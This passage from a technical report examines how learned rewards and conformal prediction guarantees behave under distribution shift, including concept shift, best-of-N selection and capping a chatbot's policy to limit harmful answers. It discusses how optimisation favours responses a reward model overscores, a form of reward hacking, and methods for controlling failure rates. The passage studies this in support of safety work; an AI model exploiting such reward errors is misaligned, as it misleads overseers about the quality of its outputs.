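which is 181/T with these settings. After 1,000 predictions that is 18 percentage points, and after 10,000 it is 1.8. Most of this allowance is for sets that are too wide. For misses alone, the same argument gives a much smaller limit. Since αₜ starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, there can never be more than 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses beyond the intended 10%.

This guarantee holds for any data sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method for safety analysis with learned environment models, also stresses that the guarantee does not require exchangeability.

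But the guarantee applies only to long-run average coverage. Suppose each error is larger than all the errors before it. Every finite set then misses the true label, and αₜ falls until it drops below 0. The next set is infinite, so it contains the label, and αₜ starts to rise again. In the long run, 90% of the sets are infinite and the other 10% miss, so average coverage meets the 90% target even though no finite set contains the true label.

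The method also adjusts only after it has made mistakes. If a sudden change cuts coverage to 50%, αₜ at first falls by about 0.002 per prediction, and at that rate it would take about 50 predictions to fall from 0.1 to 0. A larger γ speeds this up but makes the sets swing between too narrow and too wide. For a reward model, a person would also have to judge each of those predictions before the next one is made.

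On real data, the method has performed much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving periods of 500 trading days. They show four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage for these four varied no more than it would if each prediction failed independently 10% of the time.

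Guarantees over shorter periods need more assumptions. For these, the original paper assumed that the user knows the size of the shift, that the data follow a hidden Markov model (in which an unseen state drives the changes) and that nobody refits the predictor. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls all three unrealistic and removes them with a version that adapts to the size of the shift, though bounding the distance from the ideal level still requires the scores to have a smooth distribution.

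### Detecting the change

A user can detect a change in the inputs without labels, for example by checking whether the classifier that estimates the weights does better than chance on held-out inputs. Testing for a change in the labels given the inputs requires labels from the target distribution.

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) describes a test that works as a series of bets. The test ranks each new case by how unusual it looks among earlier cases with the same label, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets at fair odds that some ranks will occur more often than others. As long as nothing changes, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a large capital is evidence of change. The user can check the capital after every case without increasing the risk of a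 false alarm.

Vovk tried this on 9,298 scanned handwritten digits. The capital reached about 10¹⁰, with most of the growth in the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. Images of the same digit had therefore changed. A companion test for changes in how often each digit occurred ended with capital above 10¹⁸.

Unlike this report, he defines concept shift as a change in the distribution of inputs given labels, which suits handwritten digits because writers choose a digit and then produce the image. Covariate shift can also cause such a change, so his test alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from a change in the distribution of labels given inputs. Label shift, which his companion test detects, can also change the distribution of labels given inputs. For example, if flu becomes more common, someone with a cough becomes more likely to have it.

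A simpler check on coverage is to count misses on labelled target cases. If coverage has fallen to 55%, as it did for the weighted sets when group B's scores spread out, a sample of 20 labelled cases will contain nine misses on average. At 90% coverage, only about one sample in 17,000 would contain nine or more. Correct weights would have kept coverage at 90% under covariate shift alone, so a result like this means that either the weights are wrong or the distribution of labels given the inputs has changed. A small loss is much harder to detect. If coverage has fallen to 85%, 20 cases will contain three misses on average, but about a third of samples would contain three or more even at 90% coverage.

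## Is extending a learned reward to novel situations covariate shift or concept shift?

Measuring how often prediction sets miss the true label requires labelled cases from the target distribution, and a novel situation may have none. Developers who want to use a learned reward there must therefore work out in advance whether to expect covariate shift or concept shift. Armstrong's account of model splintering suggests concept shift, which weighting cannot correct. Whether this is right depends on what counts as the input and what counts as the label.

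### How concepts and rewards splinter

Armstrong treats words such as "happiness" as summaries of many features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to smile, tell surveys that they are happy and have certain chemicals in their brains. All of them so far have also been living beings with a continuing identity, which is too obvious for anyone to mention. It hardly matters which features a learner relies on while they occur together, but in unusual situations some occur without the others. Someone with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever without the other features. It is harder to say whether a person who cannot form new memories is truly happy.

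When the features a reward depends on separate, model splintering becomes reward splintering, and the reward is ambiguous or invalid. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of extending a concept to situations where this happens. The task can be trivial, since a car in a new colour is still a car. It can also have more than one answer, as with the everyday notion of temperature, which has developed into at least two modern concepts, a quantity in physics and the sensation of heat.

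Armstrong's test for reward splintering compares a coarse description of the world with a finer one. It uses all the simple reward functions on the finer description that match the old reward in the training situations. If these functions disagree with each other in other situations, the reward has splintered; otherwise, the extra detail is harmless.

His toy example uses pictures of faces. Every smiling face in the training data has the word "happy" written on the picture, and every other face has the word "sad". A reward for smiles and a reward for the word "happy" both fit these pictures perfectly, and so does any weighted average of the two. Then an AI learns to change the text, and the two rewards give opposite answers on new pictures in which someone who isn't smiling has the caption "happy".

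Unlabelled images can show which features occurred together in training but no longer do. Armstrong describes a task in which each training image shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a classifier could succeed with any of hundreds, such as the left-hand curve of the upper zero. If the new images often pair a zero with a one, the upper and lower digits are the features worth distinguishing. If the new images mix left and right halves of digits, other features matter. In either case, the images show which features to ask about, but a person still has to say which one should determine the label.

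### Why the reward for a given feature changes

Let s be a complete situation and x the description of it that the learner receives. Many situations can share one description. The distribution of labels given x is therefore an average over them:

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) · P(y | s)

Suppose the right label for each complete situation never changes. Under the target distribution, the average becomes

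Q(y | x) = Σ Q(s | x) · P(y | s)

The last factor is the same in both lines, but the mixture of situations behind x may differ. If it does, Q(y | x) can differ from P(y | x) even if no one's values have changed, and that difference is concept shift by definition.

Consider a reward model whose only input is whether a person is smiling. The developers ask each person whether they are happy, and the label is "good" if they are. In training, 98% of smiling people are happy. The developers then install the system in a chain of shops where staff are told to smile at customers, and only 30% of smiling people are happy. For simplicity, suppose that in both settings everyone who smiles on instruction is unhappy and everyone else who smiles is happy. Counting "good" as 1 and any other label as 0, the average label for a smile was 0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · 0 = 98% in training and is 0.30 · 1 + 0.70 · 0 = 30%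 in the shops.

At 90% nominal coverage, the prediction set for a smile contains only the label "good", because that label was right for 98% of the smiling people in the calibration data. If smiles are as common in the shops as they were in training, the likelihood ratio of a smile is 1, so weighting leaves the set unchanged. Every check on the inputs passes, but the set contains the correct label for only 30% of smiling people in the shops.

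No method can do much better with this description of the faces. Neither label is right for 90% of the smiling people in the shops, so a fixed set can cover 90% of them only by including both labels, which makes it useless.

A feature missing from the description causes concept shift only if it affects the label and has become more or less common among cases with the same description. If the smiling people in the shops were also older than those in training, but age had no bearing on happiness, the label distribution for smiling people would not change. Missing features that do cause concept shift were also the suspected reason for so much of it in the census data.

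Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can fail even when the change is visible. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his colleagues then tested ways for the agent to detect unfamiliar inputs and hand control to a mentor. Two of the more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random, although the coin's new position was visible on the screen. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors usually face. The smiling faces are a harder case because the description the learner receives contains no change to detect.

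### The same faces with one more feature

If the description also records whether the person is smiling on instruction, the same change is covariate shift with complete overlap. Given this fuller description, the label distribution is the same in training and in the shops, and only the frequencies of the two kinds of smile differ. Smiles on instruction made up 2% of smiles in training and make up 70% in the shops, so their likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.02 = 35. For other smiles, the ratio is 0.30/0.98, or about 0.31.

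Weighting can therefore restore coverage. By the earlier rule of thumb, an input with weight 35 needs at least about 9 × 35 = 315 calibration cases, which here are smiling people.

The developers also have to refit the predictor, because the old one gives the same scores to both kinds of smile. Weighting those scores would restore coverage only by putting both labels in every prediction set. A predictor that uses the new feature can return "not good" for the instructed smiles and "good" for the rest.

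If nobody in the training data had smiled on instruction, the extra feature would not have helped, because there would have been no overlap.

These changes follow an exact accounting rule. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions of complete situations is a sum of two terms:

total divergence = divergence in x + average divergence in s given x

Weights can correct for the first term. The learner cannot observe the second, which is an upper bound on the concept shift, measured by the divergence in labels given x. When the learner sees only smiles, the first term is 0 for the smiling people and the second is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.98) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.02), or about 2.13. With the extra feature, the first term is 2.13 and the second is 0. A finer description leaves the new situations as different from the old ones as before, but it moves the difference into the first term,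 where larger weights can correct for it.

Taken to the extreme, this turns every concept shift into covariate shift. If the courier firm added the date to its inputs, no input from before the new speed limit could recur after it, so the speed limit would no longer change how long a trip takes for a given input. But no new input would have a counterpart in the calibration data either. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in the AXRP interview, makes a similar point using the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps getting longer. If a description of each day includes the record's length, practically every day differs from all earlier days. In principle, someone's wishes about their bank balance could reverse when the record reaches a certain length, and no past data could rule that out.

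Armstrong replies that one should ignore such reversals unless people's behaviour hints at them. That seems right, but it is an assumption about the reward that a person has to supply. If we leave the length of the blockchain out of the description, we assume that the reward does not depend on it. We make the same kind of assumption when we leave out the reason for a smile, and in the shops that assumption is false.

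### The case for calling it covariate shift

Many researchers would resist calling any of this "concept shift". In the smiling example, the people who labelled the training data never valued smiles for their own sake, and if they could see the whole situation in the shops, they would label it by the same standard of happiness they had always used. On this view, each complete situation has one true reward and only the distribution of situations changes, so a learner that goes wrong has failed to learn a fixed function.

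*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) puts this view in a standard technical form. It assumes a fixed target function, so any change in the distribution is covariate shift, and it distinguishes two types. Subpopulation shift is covariate shift with overlap, meaning that every target input could also have occurred in the source. Domain generalization is covariate shift without overlap, meaning that some target inputs could not have occurred in the source.

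Zhai concentrates on subpopulation shift. He argues that large models train on so much data that a test input is unlikely to be entirely new, and that developers normally fine-tune a model before using it on a different distribution. Neither reason applies well to a learned reward in a novel situation, because human judgements are far scarcer than raw text and fine-tuning a reward model requires the judgements that are missing.

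The fixed-reward view has a practical advantage because it directs attention to the missing data. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then meets one with a vase on it. The training data fit breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot lacks an example, which it could get by asking its owner one question, so it would be odd to describe this as a change in how people feel about vases.

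Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, apply the view to robots that learn from demonstrations. They take the person's intent as fixed and look for a way to reuse the old reward on new objects. Suppose someone has shown a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class:

1. A language model compares the demonstration with other ways the robot could have moved and infers an intent, such as "pack art supplies".
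2. When a new object appears, say modelling clay, the language model judges whether it serves that intent.
3. If it does, the robot treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush and applies the reward it has already learned. If not, it treats the object as a distraction.

In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name similarity. Those methods tended to confuse the paintbrush with a dish scrubber or a toothbrush.

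Amin and colleagues restore overlap by making the description coarser. Modelling clay never appeared in training, but other objects that fit the description "an object that serves the intent" did. The method is sound as long as all the situations it merges deserve the same reward. Otherwise, it can cause concept shift. If the intent had been to set aside painting supplies, merging clay with paintbrushes would have put situations with different rewards under one description, just as the word "smile" did.

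The fixed-reward view is strongest for chatbots. The reward model's input is the same prompt and response that the rater reads, so it contains everything about the case that the rater could have used. If the label is the rating, and the raters and their instructions stay the same, the distribution of ratings for a given response cannot change, however strange the response is, so every shift in the responses is covariate shift. The newest responses are still difficult because nobody has rated anything like them.

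But this argument works because it defines the label as a rating. A rater who saw only photographs of the smiling people would call an instructed smile happy in the shops, as in training, so a prediction set for the rater's judgement would keep its coverage. Someone who calibrates on ratings but reads the guarantee as one about happiness has changed the label between calibration and use, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct this. Developers who care about the quality of an answer, and not only its rating, need a separate argument that ratings still track quality in the new situations.

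### When the evaluators change

Standards change, so the same complete situation can get a different label later, contrary to what the fixed-reward view assumes. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is the sentence "all men are created equal", which people later extended to votes for women. He counts this as a successful extrapolation, even though it contradicts what its writers intended. An evaluator from 1776 and a suffragette would have given opposite labels to a woman being turned away from a polling station, and no further detail about the event would have made them agree.

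This is concept shift no matter how much detail the description of the situation includes. Adding the evaluator's era to the input would turn it into covariate shift in name, but the calibration data contain no future eras, so the overlap condition would fail.

A change in the mix of evaluators is easier to handle than a change in their standards. Suppose novices approve 90% of long answers and experts approve 40%, and these standards stay fixed. If the share of experts rises from 10% to 50%, approval of long answers falls from 85% to 65%. If a reward model's only input is the answer, this drop is indistinguishable from a change in the evaluators' standards. Once the calibration data record who gave each judgement, the change is covariate shift. Experts then get a weight of 5, which takes about 45 calibration cases.

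In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for agents that learn by trial and error. They split each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen action is carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. A new rule for assigning rewards changes the reward component. An agent that reaches states its data hardly cover has a different problem, which can arise even when the environment hasn't changed. The two can look alike from outside because performance falls in both. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying the changed component from the data alone as an open problem. In their experiments, they knew which component had changed because they had changed it themselves.

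When standards change, users of conformal prediction must also decide whose judgements the guarantee should cover, since the method can be applied to either the old standard or the new one. A firm that wants to predict the judgements of its present customers needs recent labels. A developer who wants a system to keep to the principles its designers agreed on may prefer the original evaluators' standard, in which case later judgements are not the target.

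### When there is no settled judgement

Sometimes there is no label to predict. Armstrong doubts that there is a "true essence of human value" that determines an answer to every question. He thinks the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for people who have never worked it out. The value of happiness without lasting memory may be undefined too. The rights of Neanderthals might also have been undefined if they had survived in large numbers, since the idea of human rights has been easy to extend partly because the line between humans and other animals is so clear.

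Coverage loses its meaning when nothing determines whose answer counts or how the question should be asked. Disagreement alone doesn't create this problem. If 60% of raters approve of an answer and 40% do not, the label of a randomly chosen rater has a well-defined distribution, and a prediction set can cover it 90% of the time. But Armstrong remarks that fairness can be made to favour almost any behaviour in a story, depending on how one tells it. Suppose one account of a patient without lasting memory leads 80% of people to call the patient happy, while another, equally accurate account leads only 30% to do so. The set containing only "happy" then has 80% coverage under the first account and 30% under the second. Neither more facts about the patient nor more calibration data would show which figure is right.

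Calling this concept shift would be misleading, because concept shift is a difference between two label distributions, and here the second does not exist yet. Developers can create one by fixing a labeling procedure, such as having a specified panel answer a specified question after reading a specified account. Coverage then has a definite meaning, and developers can use the panel's labels to achieve it. The guarantee would cover only what the panel will answer, and whether the panel is the right authority is a question for ethics or politics. Armstrong's proposal to act on a cautious mix of the possible rewards is a rule for choosing actions and does not supply the missing label.

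### Which name fits which case

The dispute is partly about words, but the name matters because each one comes with a different remedy.

| What has happened | Name | What can restore coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The situations behind a description have changed, and the description leaves out the feature that matters | Concept shift | Record the feature, or label new cases |
| The description includes that feature, and training contained cases like the new ones | Covariate shift | Weighting |
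| The description includes that feature, but training contained no such cases | Covariate shift without overlap | New labels, or an assumption about which old cases are equivalent |
| Evaluators apply a new standard to the same complete situation | Concept shift | Labels from the evaluators who now count |
| No settled judgement exists | Neither | A decision about what the label is |

Reward splintering, as Armstrong tests for it, can be described as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which features the learner uses. If two rewards agree in every situation the training distribution can produce, they can differ only in situations it cannot produce. When the features are fine enough to distinguish those situations, splintering is a failure of overlap. When they are coarser, it is concept shift, because a familiar feature now stands for a different mixture of situations. In the example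 of pictures with captions, the meaning of "happy" has changed for a learner that uses only the caption, while a learner that also uses the face is given a combination it has never seen before.

Reward extrapolation is concept shift only when the reward model is given just a few features of a situation or when evaluators change their standards. If the model is given everything its raters read, and the raters have not changed, the problem is better described as missing overlap between the old and new situations. Weighting fails in that case too, but new labels would add to the old ones instead of replacing them.

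### What happens to reward models in new domains

Tests of reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better response a higher reward. Guessing gets half of the pairs right. Accuracy can fall steeply even when the right answers have not changed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually clear example.

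Researchers compared two ways of getting a reward from a language model. An explicit reward model adds an output layer that computes the reward from the language model's internal representation of a response. An implicit one computes it by comparing the probability the language model assigns to the response with the probability a reference model assigns. The researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of model to score the agreeing responses higher. Then they reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models, which had also been perfect on the original wording, ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing.

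Agreement was the right answer before and after the change, so the task had no concept shift. The new responses were outside the training data in their wording but matched the old ones in meaning. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the fact that explicit models depend on the responses mainly through internal representations, which tend to encode meaning, while implicit models are more sensitive to the particular words. How well a reward carries over therefore depends on which features of the responses the model relies on, and these may not be the ones its developers had in mind.

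They also trained reward models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics problems from another collection, whose solutions differ mainly in surface form, and on two new domains, code and general conversation. For the explicit models in this comparison, they used a variant in which the reward is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good.

| Reward model | Held-out mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | New domains |
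|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (asks for "Yes") | 97.9% | 91.8% | 56.3% |
| Implicit | 97.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% |

Both kinds of model were close to guessing in the new domains, and their low accuracy limits the coverage of conformal sets. Suppose a user calibrates 90% sets for which response in a pair is better, scoring each answer as one minus the probability the model gives it. A model that ranks 97.9% of the calibration pairs correctly gives the true answer a probability above one half in all of those pairs, so the 90% threshold lies below one half. No set can then contain both answers, and a set contains the true answer only if the model ranks the pair correctly. Coverage therefore cannot exceed accuracy, which limits it to at most 56.3% in the new domains.

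That would be a loss of more than 30 points, and its cause is uncertain. Whether code works does not depend on anyone's taste, so moving from mathematics to code looks like covariate shift without overlap. Moving to general conversation changes the standard as well as the subject, because a good response there is one that evaluators prefer, and correctness is only part of that.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the general standard more nearly constant in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used three collections of judgements about which response is more helpful and three about which is less harmful. They trained reward models on one collection and tested them on the others of the same type. A small model first learned from the original labels, then labelled further examples to train a larger model. This arrangement imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They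 compared the result with the same large model trained directly on original labels.

With the simplest training method, the large model fell short of this benchmark by an average of 1.01 percentage points on held-out cases from its own collection and 6.37 points on the other collections. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of the 6.37 points to the small model's imperfect labels. The other 5.2 points remain even when the large model learns from the original labels. Le and colleagues also tested three other training methods, including one of their own that keeps the model's internal representations close to what they were before training. For every method, the same 5.2 points remain after subtracting the part due to imperfect labels.

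Those 5.2 points can't be attributed to concept shift alone, because collections that share a name such as "helpful" differ in their prompts and style of responses as well as in their labelling instructions and what the evaluators prefer. One of them, UltraFeedback, takes its judgements from an AI. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and say that their experiments cannot separate its parts. Separating them would require holding the evaluators fixed, for instance by having one group of people judge responses from all the collections under the same instructions. Any loss that remained would have come from the responses, and the rest from differences between evaluators.

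## What changes when the agent itself chooses the new inputs?

In these tests of reward models, researchers chose the source of the new responses. When developers train a chatbot on a learned reward, the reward model influences which responses the chatbot produces next, and training favours those the reward model scores too highly.

Under this kind of shift, the developers can often compute the likelihood ratio exactly instead of estimating it, because they control the process that produces the new responses.

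### A model that selects its own test cases

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this *feedback covariate shift*. Its main example is a protein engineer who measures the brightness of some sequences, fits a model to the measurements and uses the model to propose a brighter sequence. Brightness is a physical property of the sequence, so the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. But the distribution of new sequences depends on the old measurements. If noise makes a few sequences look too bright, the model will overrate similar sequences, and the engineer will tend to choose one of those.

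The weighted guarantee requires a target distribution that does not depend on the calibration cases. Split conformal prediction meets this requirement because the engineer fits the model to one part of the data and calibrates on the other. Once the model is fitted, the distribution of new sequences is fixed regardless of the calibration data, so the shift is ordinary covariate shift.

An engineer with only a hundred measurements may not want to set half of them aside. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore extend the card argument to data that serve for both fitting and calibration. Suppose card i is the new case. The other n cards were then the training data, and a model fitted to them would have produced its own distribution of new inputs. The weight of card i is therefore

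Q₋ᵢ(xᵢ) / P(xᵢ)

where Q₋ᵢ is the distribution that results from fitting the model to every card except i. With these weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of cases, provided overlap holds and the order of the training data does not matter. The label factor still cancels, for the same reason as before.

The drawback is the amount of computation. The label on the new card is unknown, so the engineer has to refit the models for each candidate label. With 96 measurements and 111 candidate labels, this takes 97 × 111 = 10,767 fits. For some simple models, including ridge regression (a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small), a shortcut reduces this to 97 fits.

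Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein with known brightness. They chose new sequences with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness), so a larger λ favors high predictions more strongly. For blue fluorescence, coverage never exceeded 92.4% at a nominal 90%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. But they widened as λ increased, and with little data many included every brightness in the dataset.

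Red fluorescence was harder to predict, and the intervals would have given an engineer a reason to stop raising λ that the predictions alone would not. As λ rose above 2, predicted brightness kept increasing, but the lower end of the interval exceeded the brightness of a known parent protein less and less often.

### Several rounds of choosing

Chatbot training and laboratory research usually involve many rounds, each of which depends on the data from all the previous ones. Prinster and colleagues treat this as a case of their theorem for arbitrary joint distributions. The density of the whole sequence of cases splits into two products:

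(the product of p(xⱼ | all earlier cases)) · (the product of p(yⱼ | xⱼ))

The first product depends on the order of the cases, because each choice of input depends on what came before. The second product is the same in every order, so it cancels from the weights unless people change their standards between rounds.

The first product contains only the probabilities with which the agent chose its inputs, and whoever runs the agent can look these up. The exact weights still require a lot of computation. After 32 initial cases and five rounds, they involve about 33 · 34 · 35 · 36 · 37 terms, or 52 million. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by using only the most recent rounds. Using two rounds reduces the number of terms to 36 · 37 = 1,332.

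The approximation no longer has an exact guarantee, but in a test with five rounds of protein design, it kept coverage above the target while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method both fell below it. In a test with a neural network, using three or four recent rounds kept coverage on target for ten rounds, although some intervals were infinite.

### A ratio that nobody has to estimate

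A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A chatbot's actions are its responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities the language model gives to each successive token (a word or word fragment). Developers can compute this product under the old and new policies, and the ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio for that response.

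This removes the estimation error that made weighting unreliable for inputs with many features. If prompts come from the same distribution as before, weighting is valid as long as people's ratings of a given response stay the same and the old policy could have produced every response the new one gives.

The ratio can be large even when it is known, because differences between the policies multiply across tokens. If the new policy makes each of a response's 200 tokens 5% more probable, the ratio is about 17,000, and a finite 90% interval requires about 156,000 calibration cases.

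### Choosing the best of N responses

A common way to use a reward model without further training is to draw N responses from the chatbot and return the highest-scoring one. A short calculation gives the weights for this policy.

1. For a given response, let u be the share of the chatbot's responses to the same prompt that score lower.
2. The response wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1).
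3. Any of the N draws could have produced it, so, if scores never tie,

   w = N · u^(N−1)

The ratio is largest for the top-scoring responses, where u is close to 1 and w is close to N. The average of w² over the old policy is N²/(2N − 1), so the effective sample size is (2N − 1)/N² times the actual sample size.

| Responses drawn | Largest ratio | Calibration cases for a finite 90% interval at the top | Effective share of the sample |
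|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 36 | 44% |
| 16 | 16 | 144 | 12% |
| 64 | 64 | 576 | 3.1% |
| 256 | 256 | 2,304 | 0.8% |

With N = 64, the 576 cases carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. A sample size of 576 is also only a rough minimum, because the total weight varies from batch to batch. About half of all batches of that size would still give an infinite interval for a response at the very top.

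Most calibration cases have almost no weight. A response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.08, one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 34, and only responses in the top 6.4% have a weight above 1. It would be far cheaper to have people rate some responses that the new policy selected. Those ratings need no weights, and nine are enough for a finite interval.

Best-of-N is a favourable case because it returns only responses that the old policy could have given, so overlap always holds. Developers can also find u without new human judgements, by drawing more responses to the same prompt and scoring them with the reward model. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like N on the ratio, so the ratio can grow much larger.

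### Coverage of the action an optimiser picks

A guarantee for a typical action can fail completely for the action an agent chooses. Suppose an agent can take any of 1,000 actions and has a 90% range for the reward of each. Coverage of 90% allows 100 of these ranges to miss the true reward. Say every action is really worth 5 and each range extends 2 points either side of the prediction. If 50 predictions are below 3, 50 are above 7 and the other 900 are in between, coverage over the whole list is exactly 90%. But the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, which is one of the 50 above 7, so the range for its chosen action doesn't contain the true reward.

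Ranking the actions by the bottom of each range would not help here, because all the ranges have the same width and the order stays the same. It would help only if the ranges were wider for less reliable predictions.

*Conformal Policy Control* relates this problem to the *optimizer's curse*, a term from decision analysis for the disappointment that follows when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the estimate for the chosen option can be too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. If 64 options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 2.3 standard deviations on average.

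One remedy is to treat the choice as part of the policy. Picking the highest prediction among 1,000 random draws is best-of-N with N = 1,000, so the correct weights reach 1,000, and a finite range for the top action requires about 9,000 calibration cases. Another remedy is to make all 1,000 ranges correct at once with 90% probability by allowing each a miss rate of 0.01%, so that the miss rates add up to 10%. A finite range at that level requires 9,999 calibration cases.

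The methods have similar drawbacks, but the first requires a selection rule that does not depend on the calibration data. Developers violate this requirement if, for example, they estimate the failure rates of several trained chatbots on the same calibration data and release the most capable one that looks safe. This favours a chatbot whose estimated failure rate is too low by chance.

### Capping the change in behaviour

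*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and others) offers a way for an agent to choose new inputs while keeping a guarantee. The method starts with a safe policy that is already in use and has an acceptable failure rate, and an optimised policy that performs better according to the learned reward but has never been used. It then finds a policy between the two.

The goal is to keep the average loss below a level α that the user chooses. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, such as 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Other methods often add a penalty for moving away from the safe policy, but the strength of that penalty does not correspond to any particular failure rate, so users have to set it by trial and error.

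The in-between policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min(optimised probability, β · safe probability)

so β caps how many times more likely an action can become, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For a very small β this is the safe policy, and for a very large one it is the optimised policy.

Suppose a medical chatbot can give three kinds of answer. The risky kind is always harmful, and the others never are.

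| Kind of answer | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Capped policy, β = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 10% | 16.1% |
| Detailed | 39% | 50% | 80.5% |
| Risky | 1% | 40% | 3.4% |

The optimised policy improved on the safe one by giving fewer plain answers, but it also learned to give risky ones. The cap preserves most of the reduction in plain answers while removing most of the risky ones.

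The developers set β with calibration data from the safe policy:

1. Choose a small β and compute the capped policy.
2. Weight each calibration case by its capped probability divided by its safe probability.
3. Compute the weighted average loss. Include one extra case for the unknown next action, with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss.
4. If the result is at most α, try a slightly larger β. Stop before the first value at which it exceeds α.

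Suppose α is 5% and the 200 calibration cases are 120 plain answers, 78 detailed answers and 2 risky ones. At β = 2.1, a risky answer has a weight of about 3.38, and the 200 calibration weights add up to 200. The estimated loss is 3 · 3.38/203.38, or just under 5%, so the search stops near β = 2.1.

To use the capped policy, nobody has to retrain the chatbot. The system draws a response from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability

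min(1, β · safe probability / optimised probability)

If the system rejects a response, it draws another, a method called rejection sampling. In the example, the system accepts every plain and detailed answer but only about 5% of the risky ones. It accepts 62% of responses overall, so it needs 1.6 draws per answer on average. A stricter cap generally requires more draws, though when β is small, drawing from the safe policy instead can be more efficient.

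The guarantee applies to the policy that the search selects, even though the search used the calibration data. If the largest possible loss is B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, β would change on average if one calibration case were replaced by another. With α at 5%, B at 1 and ε at 0.02, the bound is 6.9%. The search has to move upwards from the safe end because a larger β does not always mean a larger loss. Starting at the other end could lead it to accept an aggressive policy that looked safe by chance.

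The theorem requires exact weights, but calculating them over several rounds takes too much computation. The researchers therefore treat all the past data as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample.

### Tests of the method

The first of the paper's three main experiments tests the search procedure without a changing policy. The researchers split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores, to limit the fraction of remaining claims that were false. This fraction can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, if a filter leaves two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the fraction from a third to a half. Across 20 target levels from 0.5% to 10%, the procedure kept the average fraction at or below the target. It also retained at least as many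 true claims as two earlier methods, and often many more.

In the second experiment, which used the full method, a model repeatedly chose which cases to learn from in three datasets, including the 1,503 airfoil measurements. The researchers marked some cases as off limits. The method kept the rate of off-limits choices at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell. Sometimes the final error was lower than without the limit.

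In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of molecular design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The method controlled this rate, and loose limits (α above 0.6) also led to slightly better sequences than no limit. The researchers think this is because the model wasted fewer attempts.

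These results show that the cap can control a failure rate while an agent continues to improve. However, a fixed rule determined which sequences were infeasible and which cases were off limits, so no action could become harmful during the experiment.

### Bounding the average error of a reward model

Instead of a range for each response, developers may want to know how wrong a reward model is on average after the policy changes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound for rewards between 0 and 1:

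average error under the new policy ≤ C · (root-mean-square error on the training distribution)

where C is the square root of the average squared likelihood ratio. The proof writes the average error under the new policy as the average of w times the error under the old one, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product.

C² is also the factor by which weighting shrinks the effective sample size. For best-of-64, C² is 32.25, so C is about 5.7. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on its training distribution could therefore have an average error as high as 0.57 on the selected responses. When N is about 200 or more, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

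Selection by score can bring the error close to the bound. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about 99% of the old policy's responses but gives the other 1% the top score of 1, when their true reward is 0. The root-mean-square error is then 0.1, and the average error is 0.01. Best-of-64 returns one of these bad responses whenever the 64 include at least one, which happens 47% of the time, so the average error rises to 0.47.

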